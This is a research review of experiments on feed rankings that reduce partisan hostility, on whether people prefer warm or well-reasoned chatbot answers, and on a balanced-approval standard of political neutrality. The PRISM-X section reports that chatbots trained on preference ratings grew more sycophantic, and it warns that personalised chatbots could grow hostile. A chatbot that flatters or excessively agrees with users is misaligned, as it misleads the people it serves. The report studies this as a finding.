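The rankings also started at different times because of delays in writing the software. The two Jigsaw-based ones began on September 6. The other three began on October 5 or 6 on X and Reddit, and on October 21 on Facebook, eight days before the pre-election survey opened. Diverse Approval had the most early problems. A bug kept it from working on the old twitter.com address until October 21, and its designers changed its rules several times. These differences make the comparison between rankings less fair, but a late start can't fully explain why some rankings had smaller estimated effects, because Add News started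 just as late and had the largest.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

The best independent evidence comes from an experiment on X in the summer of 2024, reported in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) moved hostile posts within users' feeds, without trying to find bridging posts.

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, a 2024 preprint, describes the method. A language model checked each political post for eight warning signs, including hatred of the other party, support for political violence, opposition to bipartisan cooperation and a biased view of politicized facts. Posts with at least four of these signs counted as hostile and made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

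The 1,256 participants used X as usual for three days. For the next seven days, the extension pushed hostile posts far down some participants' feeds, which cut their exposure to such posts by 91%. In a parallel experiment, it added hostile posts, which raised exposure by 23%. Each experiment had its own control group.

| Outcome, compared with the control group | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
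|---|---|---|
| Warmth toward the other party, survey afterwards (0–100) | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Warmth toward the other party, asked in the feed (0–100) | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger, asked in the feed (0–100) | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, asked in the feed (0–100) | −3.68 | +4.38 |

All of these differences are statistically significant, though the true effect on warmth afterwards could be anywhere from almost nothing to more than 4 points. The study is convincing because two separate groups moved in opposite directions, as they should if hostile posts make people colder toward their opponents. About three-quarters of participants noticed no change in their experience of X, so not many of them can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The effects did not detectably differ between Democrats and Republicans.

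Stanford University's *Social media research tool lowers the political temperature* (2025) compares the two-point improvement to three years of change in the US population. Nobody knows how long the improvement lasted, because the final survey came one day after the experiment ended. The changes in anger and sadness had disappeared by then.

Stray and colleagues describe their 1.5 points as similar to these results, but that figure is how much the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other party narrowed, while the 2.11 points are the increase in warmth toward the other party alone. If half of the narrowing came from people cooling toward their own side, warmth toward opponents rose by only about 0.7 points. A smaller effect is not surprising, because the earlier participants spent far more time with the altered feed, with X open on their computers for an average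 of 44 minutes a day.

In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) had found an even larger effect using a simulated feed, where demoting hostile posts lowered partisan animosity from about 75 to 69. So the estimates have shrunk as the experiments became longer and more realistic. The studies used different scales and posts, but the effect on a real feed would probably be nearer the bottom of the range.

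### Why earlier experiments found nothing

During the 2020 US election, researchers worked with Meta to test several changes to Facebook and Instagram. Some users got a chronological feed, some saw fewer reshared posts, some saw fewer posts from like-minded sources, and some saw no political adverts. None of these changes detectably affected polarization.

In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, Stray's team offers the simple explanation that the Meta experiments tested different algorithms. Neither a chronological feed nor a reduction in posts from like-minded sources favors conciliatory posts. The first still shows a furious post if someone the user follows has just written it, and the second makes room for the other side's posts, including the insulting ones.

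Gauthier and colleagues offer another explanation from their 2023 experiment on X. They paid 4,965 US users to spend seven weeks on either the algorithmic feed or the chronological one. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic feed moved opinions on policy and current events to the right by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no such effect.

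The likely reason is that the algorithm had changed whom people followed. It showed them more posts by political activists, and some users began following conservative activists after it was switched on. Posts from those accounts still appear in a person's chronological feed once the algorithm is switched off. The same thing could have happened on Facebook, in which case turning off the ranking in 2020 came too late to undo its effects.

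This explanation is incomplete for hostility between parties, though. If algorithms caused lasting hostility, switching one on should have raised affective polarization, but Gauthier and colleagues found no significant change in either direction. Their published estimates and p-values imply a margin of error of roughly 0.03 standard deviations, so they could easily have missed an effect as small as the 0.027 in Stray's experiment. The findings are all consistent with feed algorithms having a small influence on how people feel about the other party.

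The experiment on X may also help explain why adding news worked. X's algorithm showed posts from news organizations 58% less often than the chronological feed did, so inserting news would have restored some of the missing posts. This wouldn't explain the effect on people who mostly used Facebook or Reddit.

In a 2018 experiment cited by Gauthier and colleagues, people who stopped using Facebook altogether became less polarized, which suggests that social media contributes to polarization. Leaving Facebook removes both the ranking and the accounts a person follows, so the experiment can't show how much a better ranking would achieve.

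### How feeds compare with one-off exercises

Most attempts to reduce partisan hostility use something other than feeds, such as a video, a quiz about what opponents really think, or a conversation with an opponent. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) pooled 77 such treatments from 25 studies. The average treatment improved feelings toward the other party by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale, several times more than Stray's rankings did, but the effect faded within two weeks.

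Holliday and colleagues concluded that these treatments are not "on their own, a scalable solution" (quoted in Keskintürk, 2025, *Experiments Can’t Reduce Partisan Animosity*). In Dartmouth's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred* (2025), Westwood attributes this to political and media systems that reward outrage, which any effort aimed at individuals has to struggle against. According to the University of Pennsylvania's piece of the same title, conversation between opponents works best but is hard to offer to millions of people.

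Stray and colleagues answer that the effect of a new ranking doesn't have to last after the ranking ends, because a platform can apply it to everybody at once and keep it running. They also argue that users generally settle into a new ranking within about three months, so a six-month experiment should measure more than the effect of novelty.

This is a good argument for preferring a small, continuous change to a large, brief one, but it does not establish that the benefit builds up over time. The final survey took place while the new rankings were still running, so the experiment can't show what would happen after a platform switched them off, or whether a second year would increase the benefit.

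### Time spent and enjoyment

Platforms will care about the effect on use. Stray and colleagues report that daily time on the computer fell by about 22 seconds (about 7%) on Facebook and 12 seconds (about 11%) on Reddit, and rose by about 19 seconds (about 11%) on X. The percentages are much larger than the seconds suggest because people spent so little time there to begin with. Total time across the three platforms did not change significantly.

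The paper presents these numbers as averages for all five rankings, but they match the numbers for the two Jigsaw-based rankings almost to the thousandth of a minute. A simple average of all five would be about −0.29 on Facebook, −0.12 on Reddit and +0.13 on X. The published averages probably cover only the two Jigsaw-based rankings, so it is safer to rely on the separate results.

| Ranking | Facebook, minutes a day | Reddit | X |
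|---|---|---|---|
| Promote bridging attributes, demote toxic posts | −0.37* | −0.22* | +0.48* |
| Promote bridging attributes only | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.46* | −0.14 | +0.36* |
| Add News | −0.38* | −0.04 | +0.19 |
| Diverse Approval (predicted by a model) | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51* |

The team says it doesn't know why X differs from the other two. It takes the result as a warning against assuming that platforms already hold people's attention as well as they can, so that any improvement for society must hurt their business. But the ranking closest to diverse approval cut time on X by half a minute, or about a sixth, and didn't significantly reduce polarization, so that result alone would give a company no reason to try it.

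Other evidence about X is less encouraging than the main result. The preprint by Piccardi and colleagues reported no significant change in time spent, but The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that in the published version, people whose feeds had fewer hostile posts spent less time on X and liked fewer posts. ScienceBlog adds that they engaged at slightly higher rates with the posts they did see. Stalinski also found that hiding toxic posts reduced use. One possible reason for the difference is that Stray's experiment replaced hostile posts with posts high in bridging attributes, whereas the others only removed hostile posts, but nobody has tested this.

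Users' experience worsened slightly, by 0.038 standard deviations. The survey asked whether, on each platform, people had recently felt a meaningful connection, learned something useful, seen something that affected them badly, or seen content they considered bad for the world. The Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankings account for most of the decline. News can be depressing, and posts that contradict a reader's assumptions can be unpleasant even when they do some good. The team also says it had little chance to test the rankings on users beforehand. The ranking that promoted bridging attributes and demoted toxic posts reduced polarization about as much as Add News did, without significantly worsening users' experience, which makes it the most attractive of the five.

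An experiment on Bluesky, a smaller network that lets outsiders build their own feeds, suggests that a calmer feed can be more enjoyable. William Brady of Northwestern University and colleagues assigned 2,000 users to a chronological feed, an engagement-based feed, or a redesigned feed for eight weeks around the 2024 election. The redesigned feed demoted toxic posts and people who post constantly, and favored constructive exchanges. According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026), the engagement-based feed showed about 37% more moral outrage and political content than the chronological one before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. It also led people to see their network as more hostile to the other party. After the election, users of the redesigned feed enjoyed Bluesky more than users of the engagement-based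 feed did. Bluesky's users lean left, so they may have had fewer political opponents there to annoy them.

### Would a whole platform see a larger effect?

Stray and colleagues expect polarization to fall more if a platform adopted their rankings for everyone, for three reasons. The platform could change the feed on phones, where people do most of their scrolling. Users who became less hostile would share fewer hostile posts. And politicians, journalists and other prominent users would have a reason to write differently.

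The argument about phones is the strongest, since it assumes only that people respond to a phone feed roughly as they do to one on a computer. The evidence on sharing is mixed. Stalinski found that people posted less toxic material when they saw less of it, but on Bluesky the engagement-based feed did not significantly change what participants posted, liked or shared. None of these experiments could test how prominent accounts would respond. The overall effect would probably be larger than 1.5 points, but nobody has good grounds for estimating by how much.

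Facebook has come closer than anyone else to trying this on its own platform. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* cites a leaked document showing that Meta has used diverse approval as a signal for ranking comments. Meta has billions of real reactions and doesn't need a language model to predict what each side would like, so its version was more faithful to the idea than the one Stray and colleagues could test. This shows that the signal is practical on a large platform, but it isn't evidence that users came to dislike their opponents less.

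Members of Stray's team are now building GreenEarth, a project to offer prosocial feeds on Bluesky and related apps. It would reach people on their phones and could run for years. But people would choose these feeds, and those who do may already be less hostile than average. To isolate the feeds' effect, the team would still need to assign them at random.

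## Do people prefer chatbot answers that are compassionate and respectful?

In the main study of this question, people mostly preferred well-reasoned chatbot answers. Compassion raised an answer's rating slightly, while respect made no clear difference overall and was associated with lower ratings on controversial topics. Developers train chatbots on ratings like these, so training may do little to encourage qualities that raters don't reward. Newer studies suggest that how much people like a warm tone depends on who is rating and what they want to talk about.

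### The PRISM conversations

Kyrychenko and colleagues released their study as a preprint in March 2025. It uses PRISM, a public dataset of conversations between people and chatbots. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues built the dataset by recruiting 1,500 people born in 75 countries and having them talk to 21 language models in November and December 2023 (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024).

Before each conversation, participants chose whether to talk about anything they liked, something connected with their values, or something controversial in their community. They typed an opening message and saw answers from up to four models. They rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a hidden score from 1 to 100. The top-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two answers to rate at each turn.

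Participants received no guidelines on what makes an answer good, so the ratings reflect their own tastes. The models were instructed to keep answers to 50 words or fewer so that people wouldn't favour an answer just because it was long. All participants spoke English, and the sample leans white, Western and educated.

Kyrychenko and colleagues analysed 7,960 of the conversations, held by 1,394 people. They scored each answer with Jigsaw's classifiers for the seven bridging attributes and toxicity. Scores for reasoning and nuance were so closely correlated (about 0.9) that the researchers multiplied them into one measure, so an answer that scores 0.7 on both gets 0.49.

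They then looked at two outcomes, whether an answer was rated highest among the two to four shown and the rating itself. An answer rated 55 comes top if its rivals get 40 and 30, but not if one gets 60. The first outcome resembles the "A beat B" records that developers usually train on, while the rating also measures how much people liked an answer. For each outcome, they used a regression to estimate its association with each attribute, holding the other attributes constant. The regression also adjusted for differences in how generously people rated and how good the models were.

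### Reasoning matters most

The table shows the changes associated with a 0.1 rise in an attribute's score. An asterisk marks an effect that, according to the analysis, is at least 100 times as likely to have the sign shown as the opposite sign. The columns marked "published" give the percentages in the paper's text, and the others are recalculated from its coefficients.

| Rise of 0.1 in | Odds of coming top | Published | Rating | Published |
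|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning with nuance | +10.9%* | +18.2% | +12.9%* | +23.8% |
| Compassion | −1.0% | – | +1.8%* | +1.9% |
| Curiosity | +3.3%* | +3.8% | −1.6%* | −1.5% |
| Respect | −0.9% | – | −0.6% | – |
| Affinity | +1.3% | – | −0.2% | – |
| Personal story | −4.3%* | −3.6% | −6.3%* | −4.8% |
| Toxicity | +7.6%* | +10.7% | −6.4%* | −4.8% |

The published percentages are wrong because of a shortcut. Both analyses work on a logarithmic scale, so the effect of a 0.1 rise is:

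change = e^(coefficient × 0.1) − 1

For reasoning with nuance, the coefficient for coming top is 1.036, so a rise of 0.1 increases the odds by e^0.1036 − 1, or about 11%. Kyrychenko and colleagues instead divided the effect of a full rise from 0 to 1, which is 182%, by ten to get 18.2%. Because these effects multiply, ten successive rises of 18.2% would multiply the odds by 5.3, while the coefficient implies 2.8. Dividing by ten overstates every positive effect and understates every negative one, so raters disliked personal stories more than the paper's text suggests.

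Odds are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. If four answers each have a 25% chance of winning, an 11% rise in one answer's odds raises its chance to 27%. For the other outcome, the rating, a 12.9% rise would take a 60 to about 68, while the gain for compassion would take it to 61.

Reasoning mattered more when the subject was controversial. A 0.1 increase in the reasoning score was associated with 15.6% higher odds of an answer coming top in controversial conversations, compared with 8.0% when people talked about whatever they liked. This is the study's most encouraging result for anyone hoping that chatbots could help people through political disagreements.

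Length may partly explain this result, though. Stray's team found that Jigsaw's nuance score favours long comments, and Kyrychenko and colleagues did not adjust for length. The 50-word limit must have reduced the problem, but answers would still have varied in length. Better-reasoned answers may also have been more accurate, and the classifiers don't measure accuracy.

It makes sense that people dislike personal stories from a chatbot, since it has no life to tell stories about. When one PRISM participant asked about legalizing cannabis, they preferred a reply that described the debate to one in which the model said it was feeling nostalgic about Colorado. The Polarization Research Lab's studies suggest that people may respect a political opponent more for arguing from experience, but that doesn't carry over to a chatbot that invents the experience. Wording that helps people get along can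 therefore be a poor target for a chatbot.

### Curiosity, toxicity and respect

More curious answers had better odds of coming first but received lower ratings. The supplementary tables show that these results come from different kinds of conversation, which largely explains the difference. When people talked about whatever they liked, a 0.1 rise in curiosity raised the odds of coming first by 5.2% and had no clear effect on ratings. In conversations about values or controversies, it lowered ratings by about 3% and had no clear effect on which answer came first. Perhaps people welcome a chatbot's questions in casual conversation but find them evasive when they have asked for its view on a topic such as abortion.

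The results for toxicity are harder to explain. In the same conversations on controversial topics, a 0.1 rise in toxicity went with 9.6% higher odds of an answer ranking first but 6.3% lower ratings. This can happen if toxic answers split opinion. Suppose three people each rate a blunt answer and a polite one. Two give the blunt answer 75 and the polite one 70, but the third gives the blunt answer 5 and the polite one 70. The blunt answer wins two of the three comparisons, yet its average rating is 52, against 70 for the polite one. The logarithmic scale widens the gap, because a fall from 10 to 5 counts as much as a fall from 100 to 50.

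The toxicity result doesn't necessarily mean that people enjoyed insults. Jigsaw's classifier has wrongly flagged words for race, religion and gender. A model that tackles a controversial question will use these words more than one that declines to answer. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) found that PRISM raters favoured answers that engaged with such questions. Answers that addressed a question about abortion with real information won 11 percentage points more often, while answers that refused to give an opinion on a controversial topic won 14 points less often. The toxicity estimate is also imprecise. Its standard error implies that the true rise in the odds, across all conversations, could be anywhere from about 2% to 14%.

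Respect had no clear overall effect on ratings or the odds of coming top, but on controversial topics a 0.1 rise in respect lowered ratings by 3.6%. The odds of coming top also fell by an estimated 3.6%, but this result was not statistically significant. Affinity, meaning references to shared interests or outlooks, raised ratings in conversations on these topics by about 3%.

The regression holds reasoning and compassion constant, so it measures what respectful phrases add when answers are equally thoughtful and kind, which may be very little. These phrases also take up space. In a 50-word answer, "I understand this is a sensitive topic and I respect your perspective" uses about a quarter of the words. Such phrases also tend to come just before a refusal, and PRISM raters disliked refusals. The regression therefore does not show that people want to be treated disrespectfully.

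Preferences for compassion, respect and affinity did not clearly differ by age, gender or ethnicity, or by whether people wanted AI to reflect their values. But people who wanted AI to reflect their values gave less weight to reasoning and more to curiosity than those who did not. White participants gave more weight to reasoning than others did, and people under 45 marked down toxic answers and personal stories more than older participants did.

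### Chatbots echo the people they talk to

Kyrychenko and colleagues also compared the wording of people's opening messages with that of the answers. More compassionate messages received more compassionate answers, and the same held for affinity, respect, personal stories and nuanced reasoning. Curiosity was the exception, since messages that asked questions received more reasoning and slightly fewer questions in return, as one would expect if the chatbot was answering them.

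Toxic messages received answers that were both more toxic and more compassionate. A message's toxicity was the strongest predictor of toxicity in the answer, with a coefficient of 0.197, while no other attribute of the message had a coefficient above 0.03. The message's toxicity had a coefficient of 0.288 for compassion in the answer.

A single answer can score as both compassionate and toxic. If someone writes "My idiot boss humiliated me again", a chatbot might reply, "I'm sorry, nobody deserves to be called an idiot at work", which is sympathetic but repeats a word that the classifier associates with toxicity. Alternatively, some of the 21 models may have comforted angry users while others, with weaker safeguards, joined in. The published averages aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. They also don't prove that the models copied the users' tone, since a message about a bereavement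 will get a sympathetic answer however it is worded.

Better evidence of copying comes from Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, who studied real ChatGPT conversations in eight languages. Blevins measured how much likelier a reply is to contain a type of word when the previous message contained it:

convergence = chance of the word type in replies to messages that use it − chance of it in all replies

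If a chatbot used a noun in 20% of its replies overall but in 64% of its replies to messages containing that noun, the score would be 0.44. The chatbot averaged about that for nouns in the English conversations, while its users averaged 0.14. Nouns follow the topic, so small grammatical words such as "the", "and" and "not" are a better test of matching. The chatbot matched its users on these words about twice as strongly as they matched it (0.068 against 0.035). The users' score is close to what Blevins found in conversations between people.

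Blevins counted words rather than measuring kindness, and the conversations involved only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. But if chatbots also mirror users' tone, people have some control over how constructive a conversation will be, and someone who starts out angry may be calmed less than a bridging chatbot should calm them.

### A warmer tone wins elsewhere

Movva and colleagues also found that PRISM's raters liked a restrained style. They trained software to find recurring differences between pairs of answers, had a language model describe each difference, and estimated its effect on which answer won. Unlike Kyrychenko and colleagues, they adjusted for answer length. In PRISM, a neutral, formal tone that avoided partisan language raised an answer's win rate by 9 percentage points, and asserting definite opinions lowered it by 8.

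In *HumT DumT*, Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025) found that, across five sets of preference data, the answers people preferred were on average less human-like and less warm. The gap in human-likeness was largest in the PRISM dataset, at about 4%. Greetings were an exception, since people preferred "Hi! How can I help you?" to something curt. To measure how human an answer sounds, the researchers used an older language model, GPT-2, to compare how probable the text is after "he said" or "she said" with how probable it is after "it said". For example, "Hello!" scores high and computer code scores low. They measured warmth in a similar way, by comparing speakers such as a friend and a stranger.

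The pattern reverses on Arena, a site where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better answer. Arena's 2025 analysis used a language model to sort answers by tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral answers lost to every tone except mildly negative. Very negative answers narrowly beat neutral ones, probably because some visitors ask for them with prompts like "Roast me". Movva and colleagues likewise found that Arena's voters favoured jokes, exclamations and emojis, which PRISM's raters disliked.

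The task probably explains much of the difference. PRISM steered people toward values and controversies, where cheerfulness can seem flippant, while Arena's visitors ask for whatever they like, including jokes. This fits the result for greetings. But the topic can't fully explain the difference, because Cheng and colleagues also found a preference for less human-like answers in an earlier set of Arena votes. The models changed considerably between the two sets of votes, and being cheerful is different from being human-like. For example, an enthusiastic list of tips can be very positive without sounding as if a particular person wrote it.

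All these results are correlations, because the answers differed in content as well as tone. To isolate tone, researchers would have to write the same answer in two styles and ask people which they prefer. Cheng and colleagues came fairly close by training a version of Meta's Llama 3 to sound less human. They picked 500 questions on which it sounded noticeably less human and had three people compare each answer with the original model's. People preferred the less human version in 40% of comparisons and the original in 36%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who chose the less human version called it clearer and less wordy, and some resented a machine claiming to be sorry. Others chose the original because it was friendly. The training also changed the information in the answers, so this comparison doesn't fully isolate tone either.

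In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) held the content of the answers fixed. They had a chatbot rewrite its own neutral answers with emotional words, emojis and the opening "Amazing question!", then randomly gave 199 people either the neutral or the warm version. However, they measured how much people relied on the answers, not which version they liked. Participants rated even the neutral chatbot's warmth at 4.8 out of 7, so today's standard style may already seem fairly warm.

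### What training on these ratings does to a chatbot

In the PRISM results, compassion raised an answer's ratings a little but did not help it win. The usual training data record only which answer won, so these results suggest that training on them would do almost nothing to make a chatbot more compassionate. On controversial topics, it would slightly favour answers with higher scores from the toxicity classifier, whatever those scores reflect. Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that such records leave out important details of what people think. A developer could keep more of that information by training on the size of the gap between ratings, though the gain in compassion would still be small.

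A model can also apply a preference where it doesn't belong. Movva and colleagues found that in another dataset, mentioning environmental sustainability cut an answer's win rate by 34 percentage points, even though three-quarters of the raters were politically centrist or left-leaning. The raters seem to have objected because sustainability had nothing to do with the questions, but a model trained on their choices could learn to avoid the subject even when it is relevant. Similarly, if raters reject sympathy as out of place in answers about tax, a chatbot could learn to withhold it from someone who is grieving. Developers can reduce this risk by collecting ratings on conversations that call for compassion.

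In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested PRISM ratings in practice. In September 2025 they brought back 530 of the original participants, who talked to four chatbots at once without knowing which was which. All four used Llama 3.1 models. One was the ordinary model, and one was trained on everyone's PRISM ratings. The third was trained the same way but also learned each participant's own preferences. The fourth received a written description of the participant.

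On a 100-point scale, people rated the model trained on everyone's ratings 4.3 points higher than the ordinary model, and the individually tailored model 5.8 points higher. The model with the written description did worse than the ordinary one, largely because its answers were shorter. In general, each extra 100 characters in a first answer multiplied the odds of people choosing it by 1.57.

The two trained models' answers had also changed in character. Kirk and colleagues had a language model score the answers from 1 to 10 on several traits, then estimated how each trait related to people's ratings, controlling for answer length.

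| Trait | Change after training on PRISM | Rating points for each extra point of the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Specific, tailored content | +0.46 | +4.9 |
| Sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) | +0.50 | +2.3 |
| Relationship-seeking (acting like a friend) | +0.63 | +1.1 |

Multiplying the two columns gives a rough estimate of each change's effect. More specific content added about 2.2 points, sycophancy 1.1 and friendliness 0.7. People seem to have liked the trained models mostly because they were more useful, and friendliness contributed little.

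PRISM's raters disliked personal stories and informality, so it is still surprising that training on PRISM made a chatbot act more like a friend. One possible reason is that the trained models wrote longer answers, so they may have had more room for pleasantries. The figures for how much each trait changed don't adjust for length. The participants had also changed, as the share who used chatbots every day had grown from 5% to 32% since 2023. Whatever the cause, it is risky to use correlations in training data to predict how a trained chatbot will behave.

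Replacing human raters with a language model would distort the results further. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play the part of each participant and rank the same conversations. It picked the participant's favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. When GPT-4o held the conversations itself, it also gave less weight to relationship-seeking than the real participants did.

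Personalised models might also learn a user's bad habits. In PRISM, people who wrote toxic messages rated toxic answers higher than other people did. Kyrychenko and colleagues warn that a chatbot tailored to such a person could become steadily more hostile. The published coefficients suggest a milder problem, since toxicity appears to have lowered these users' ratings too, but by less. Tailoring also brought little benefit in PRISM-X, where the individual model scored just 1.5 points higher than the one trained on everybody's ratings.

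Developers can, however, personalise some features and not others. Movva and colleagues adjusted their predictions to whether each rater preferred paragraphs or bulleted lists, which is a harmless feature. With as few as 16 conversations from a rater, this slightly improved their predictions of that person's other choices. A developer could treat tone in the same way, so that people could have a brisker or warmer chatbot without their ratings making it more toxic.

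## Can a chatbot's answer win approval from both sides of a dispute?

PRISM's ratings can't show whether people who disagree about abortion would like the same answer, because participants asked their own questions and nobody recorded where they stood on each issue. Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, collected that information for 20 disputed policies in the United States. They found that a short answer with a paragraph for each side could win nearly equal approval from both, though people approved of it slightly less than an answer that took their side. Participants rated each answer right after reading it, so the ratings are weak evidence of whether either side would keep trusting the chatbot.

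### Maximum equal approval

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) proposed the standard that the experiment tests. Under this standard, a chatbot should answer a controversial question in the way that as many people as possible on each side would say fairly includes their view, with equal percentages of each side saying so. Stray, who also led the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, calls this maximum equal approval. It resembles Wikipedia's "neutral point of view" policy, under which editors look for wording that all parties to a dispute can accept as a fair account of their views.

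In an experiment from early 2024 that Stray cites, conversations with language models made people of all political leanings slightly more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, although nobody had told the models to persuade. A simpler approach would be to train a chatbot until it never changed anyone's politics, but it would then have to hide or argue against any fact that might change people's minds, even when they should change them. Requiring it to be truthful wouldn't be enough either, since it could mislead people by choosing which true facts to mention.

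The 2026 paper turns the proposal into a formula. Each possible answer gets an approval score from each side, which can be the percentage who approve or an average rating. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer does better with one side without doing worse with the other. The best answer is the one on the frontier with the smallest gap:

best answer = answer on the frontier with the smallest |score from side 1 − score from side 2|

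Suppose somebody asks whether to raise the minimum wage, and people on both sides rate three answers.

| Answer | Score from supporters | Score from opponents | Gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argues for the rise | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Makes the case for each side | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Declines to discuss it | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | No |

The refusal has no gap, but it is not on the frontier because both sides prefer the two-sided answer. The one-sided answer is on the frontier because no other response pleases supporters as much, but its gap is much larger than the two-sided answer's, so the two-sided answer wins. A test for slant alone would have passed the refusal, even though it helps nobody. Stray and colleagues mention refusals as an example of this problem but did not test any.

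In theory, exactly one point on the frontier gives both sides the same score. This assumes that small changes in wording can shift approval gradually, and that each side likes some answer more than the other side does. Along the frontier, one side's score rises as the other's falls, so the two can be equal only once. The lower of the two scores, called the maximin score, also peaks there.

With only a few answers to choose from, the two rules can produce different winners. Suppose a fourth answer scores 0.65 with supporters and 0.80 with opponents. That is 0.01 lower with supporters than the two-sided answer, but 0.16 higher with opponents. The fourth answer would win under maximin but not under the smallest-gap rule, which seems a weakness in the smallest-gap rule. The choice of rule made little difference in the experiment, where the same type of answer won on 60% of the issues under either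 rule.

The highest approval rate that an answer can win equally from both sides may still be low. Stray suggests that on a question as bitter as whether the war in Gaza is a genocide, even the best answer might win approval from only 20% of each side.

### The PARETO experiment

Stray and colleagues' dataset, PARETO, covers 20 policy issues on which people disagree mainly about values rather than facts. They defined the sides of each issue by people's answers to one survey question, so someone could be on the liberal side on guns and the conservative side on the death penalty. Defining sides separately for each issue was worthwhile because most participants gave a mix of liberal and conservative answers across the four issues they saw. Views on labour unions and the death penalty were only loosely related to the usual left-right divide.

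For each issue, the team took ten prompts from Reddit and edited them lightly. Two were neutral, and the other eight leaned mildly or strongly toward one side. One neutral prompt asks for opinions on gun control. A charged one asks why anyone would want "free healthcare" when it means more taxes and doctor's visits like a trip to the DMV (the driver licensing office).

Each of the 200 prompts got eight answers, for 1,600 in all. Five of the eight were default answers, one each from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Llama Maverick, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Several of these models already have newer versions. GPT-5.4 also wrote an answer for each side, then made a balanced answer by shortening those two to equal length and adding an even-handed opening and closing. The team aimed for about 150 words per answer and varied which side came first.

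The 7,434 US participants each saw four randomly chosen issues. For each issue, they stated their position, read one answer without knowing which model had written it, and rated their agreement with seven statements about it. The main results use the statement "I approve of this AI response", scored from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 1 ("strongly agree"). A score of 0.69 is therefore an average rating a little below "agree" (0.75), not the share of people who approved.

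| Type of answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Difference | Issues on which it was the best answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced (GPT-5.4) | 0.68 | 0.69 | −0.01 | 12 |
| Conservative (GPT-5.4) | 0.74 | 0.48 | +0.26 | 0 |
| Liberal (GPT-5.4) | 0.47 | 0.75 | −0.28 | 0 |
| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 | −0.06 | 2 |
| Gemini default | 0.62 | 0.69 | −0.07 | 3 |
| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 | −0.12 | 3 |
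| Llama default | 0.59 | 0.70 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 | −0.01 | 0 |

(The team calculated the differences before rounding.)

On every issue, at least one type of answer had an average approval score above 0.60 from both sides. The best answers reached 0.70 with both sides on school vouchers and on whether the First Amendment should protect hate speech, but did not do as well on abortion and healthcare.

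On average, each side rated the balanced answer only slightly lower than one that argued its own case, by 0.06, or about 8%. For the statement "This AI response is fair", the drop was at most 2%. But the drop was much larger on some issues, including 26% among conservatives on abortion and 14% among liberals on shifting police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who objected to hearing from the other side at all. "There are not two sides of this coin," one participant wrote about school vouchers.

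Participants gave very low ratings to only 4% of the balanced answers, compared with 7% of default answers and 14% of one-sided ones. People who disliked a balanced answer were more likely to call it unclear or complain of false balance than people who disliked a default answer.

### Which way the models lean

Four of the five models' default answers scored higher with liberals than with conservatives. GPT-5.4 had the largest gap, but its balanced answers closed most of it, scoring 0.08 higher with conservatives and only 0.03 lower with liberals than its default answers.

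Grok's average looks as even as that of the balanced answers, but only because its leanings cancel out. Its answers did better with liberals on abortion, affirmative action and a universal basic income, and better with conservatives on deportation, transgender athletes and taxing the wealthy. The typical size of the gap, whichever side it favours, follows from the published averages:

average gap = conservative average + liberal average − 2 × average of the lower score

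For Grok, this gives 0.60 + 0.61 − 2 × 0.56, or about 0.09. For the balanced answers, it gives 0.68 + 0.69 − 2 × 0.67, or about 0.03, which is consistent with the paper's statement that their gap averaged less than 5%. Grok's answers reached the frontier on only one issue out of 20, so on the other 19, a different answer could have suited one side better without suiting the other side less.

Charged prompts significantly lowered approval, especially of default answers. The answers themselves may not explain the whole drop, because participants were rating replies to a stranger's question, and a hostile question may have annoyed them before they read the reply. Since participants didn't ask the questions themselves, the experiment also can't show how the person asking would have reacted to a balanced reply.

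The overall averages are fairly reliable because about 3,700 people rated each type of answer. The winner on each issue is less certain because it depends on roughly 186 ratings per type, split between the two sides. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 0.3 and the sides are equal in size, chance alone would typically move the gap on one issue by about 0.04, which is larger than the gap the balanced answers usually had.

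### Slant and coverage as rival standards

An older approach is to ask people whether an answer favours one party. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed more than 10,000 Americans 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. Harrison (2025), in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*, reports that on 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left. For example, an Alibaba model's answer on the death penalty supported abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and people rated it as left-leaning.

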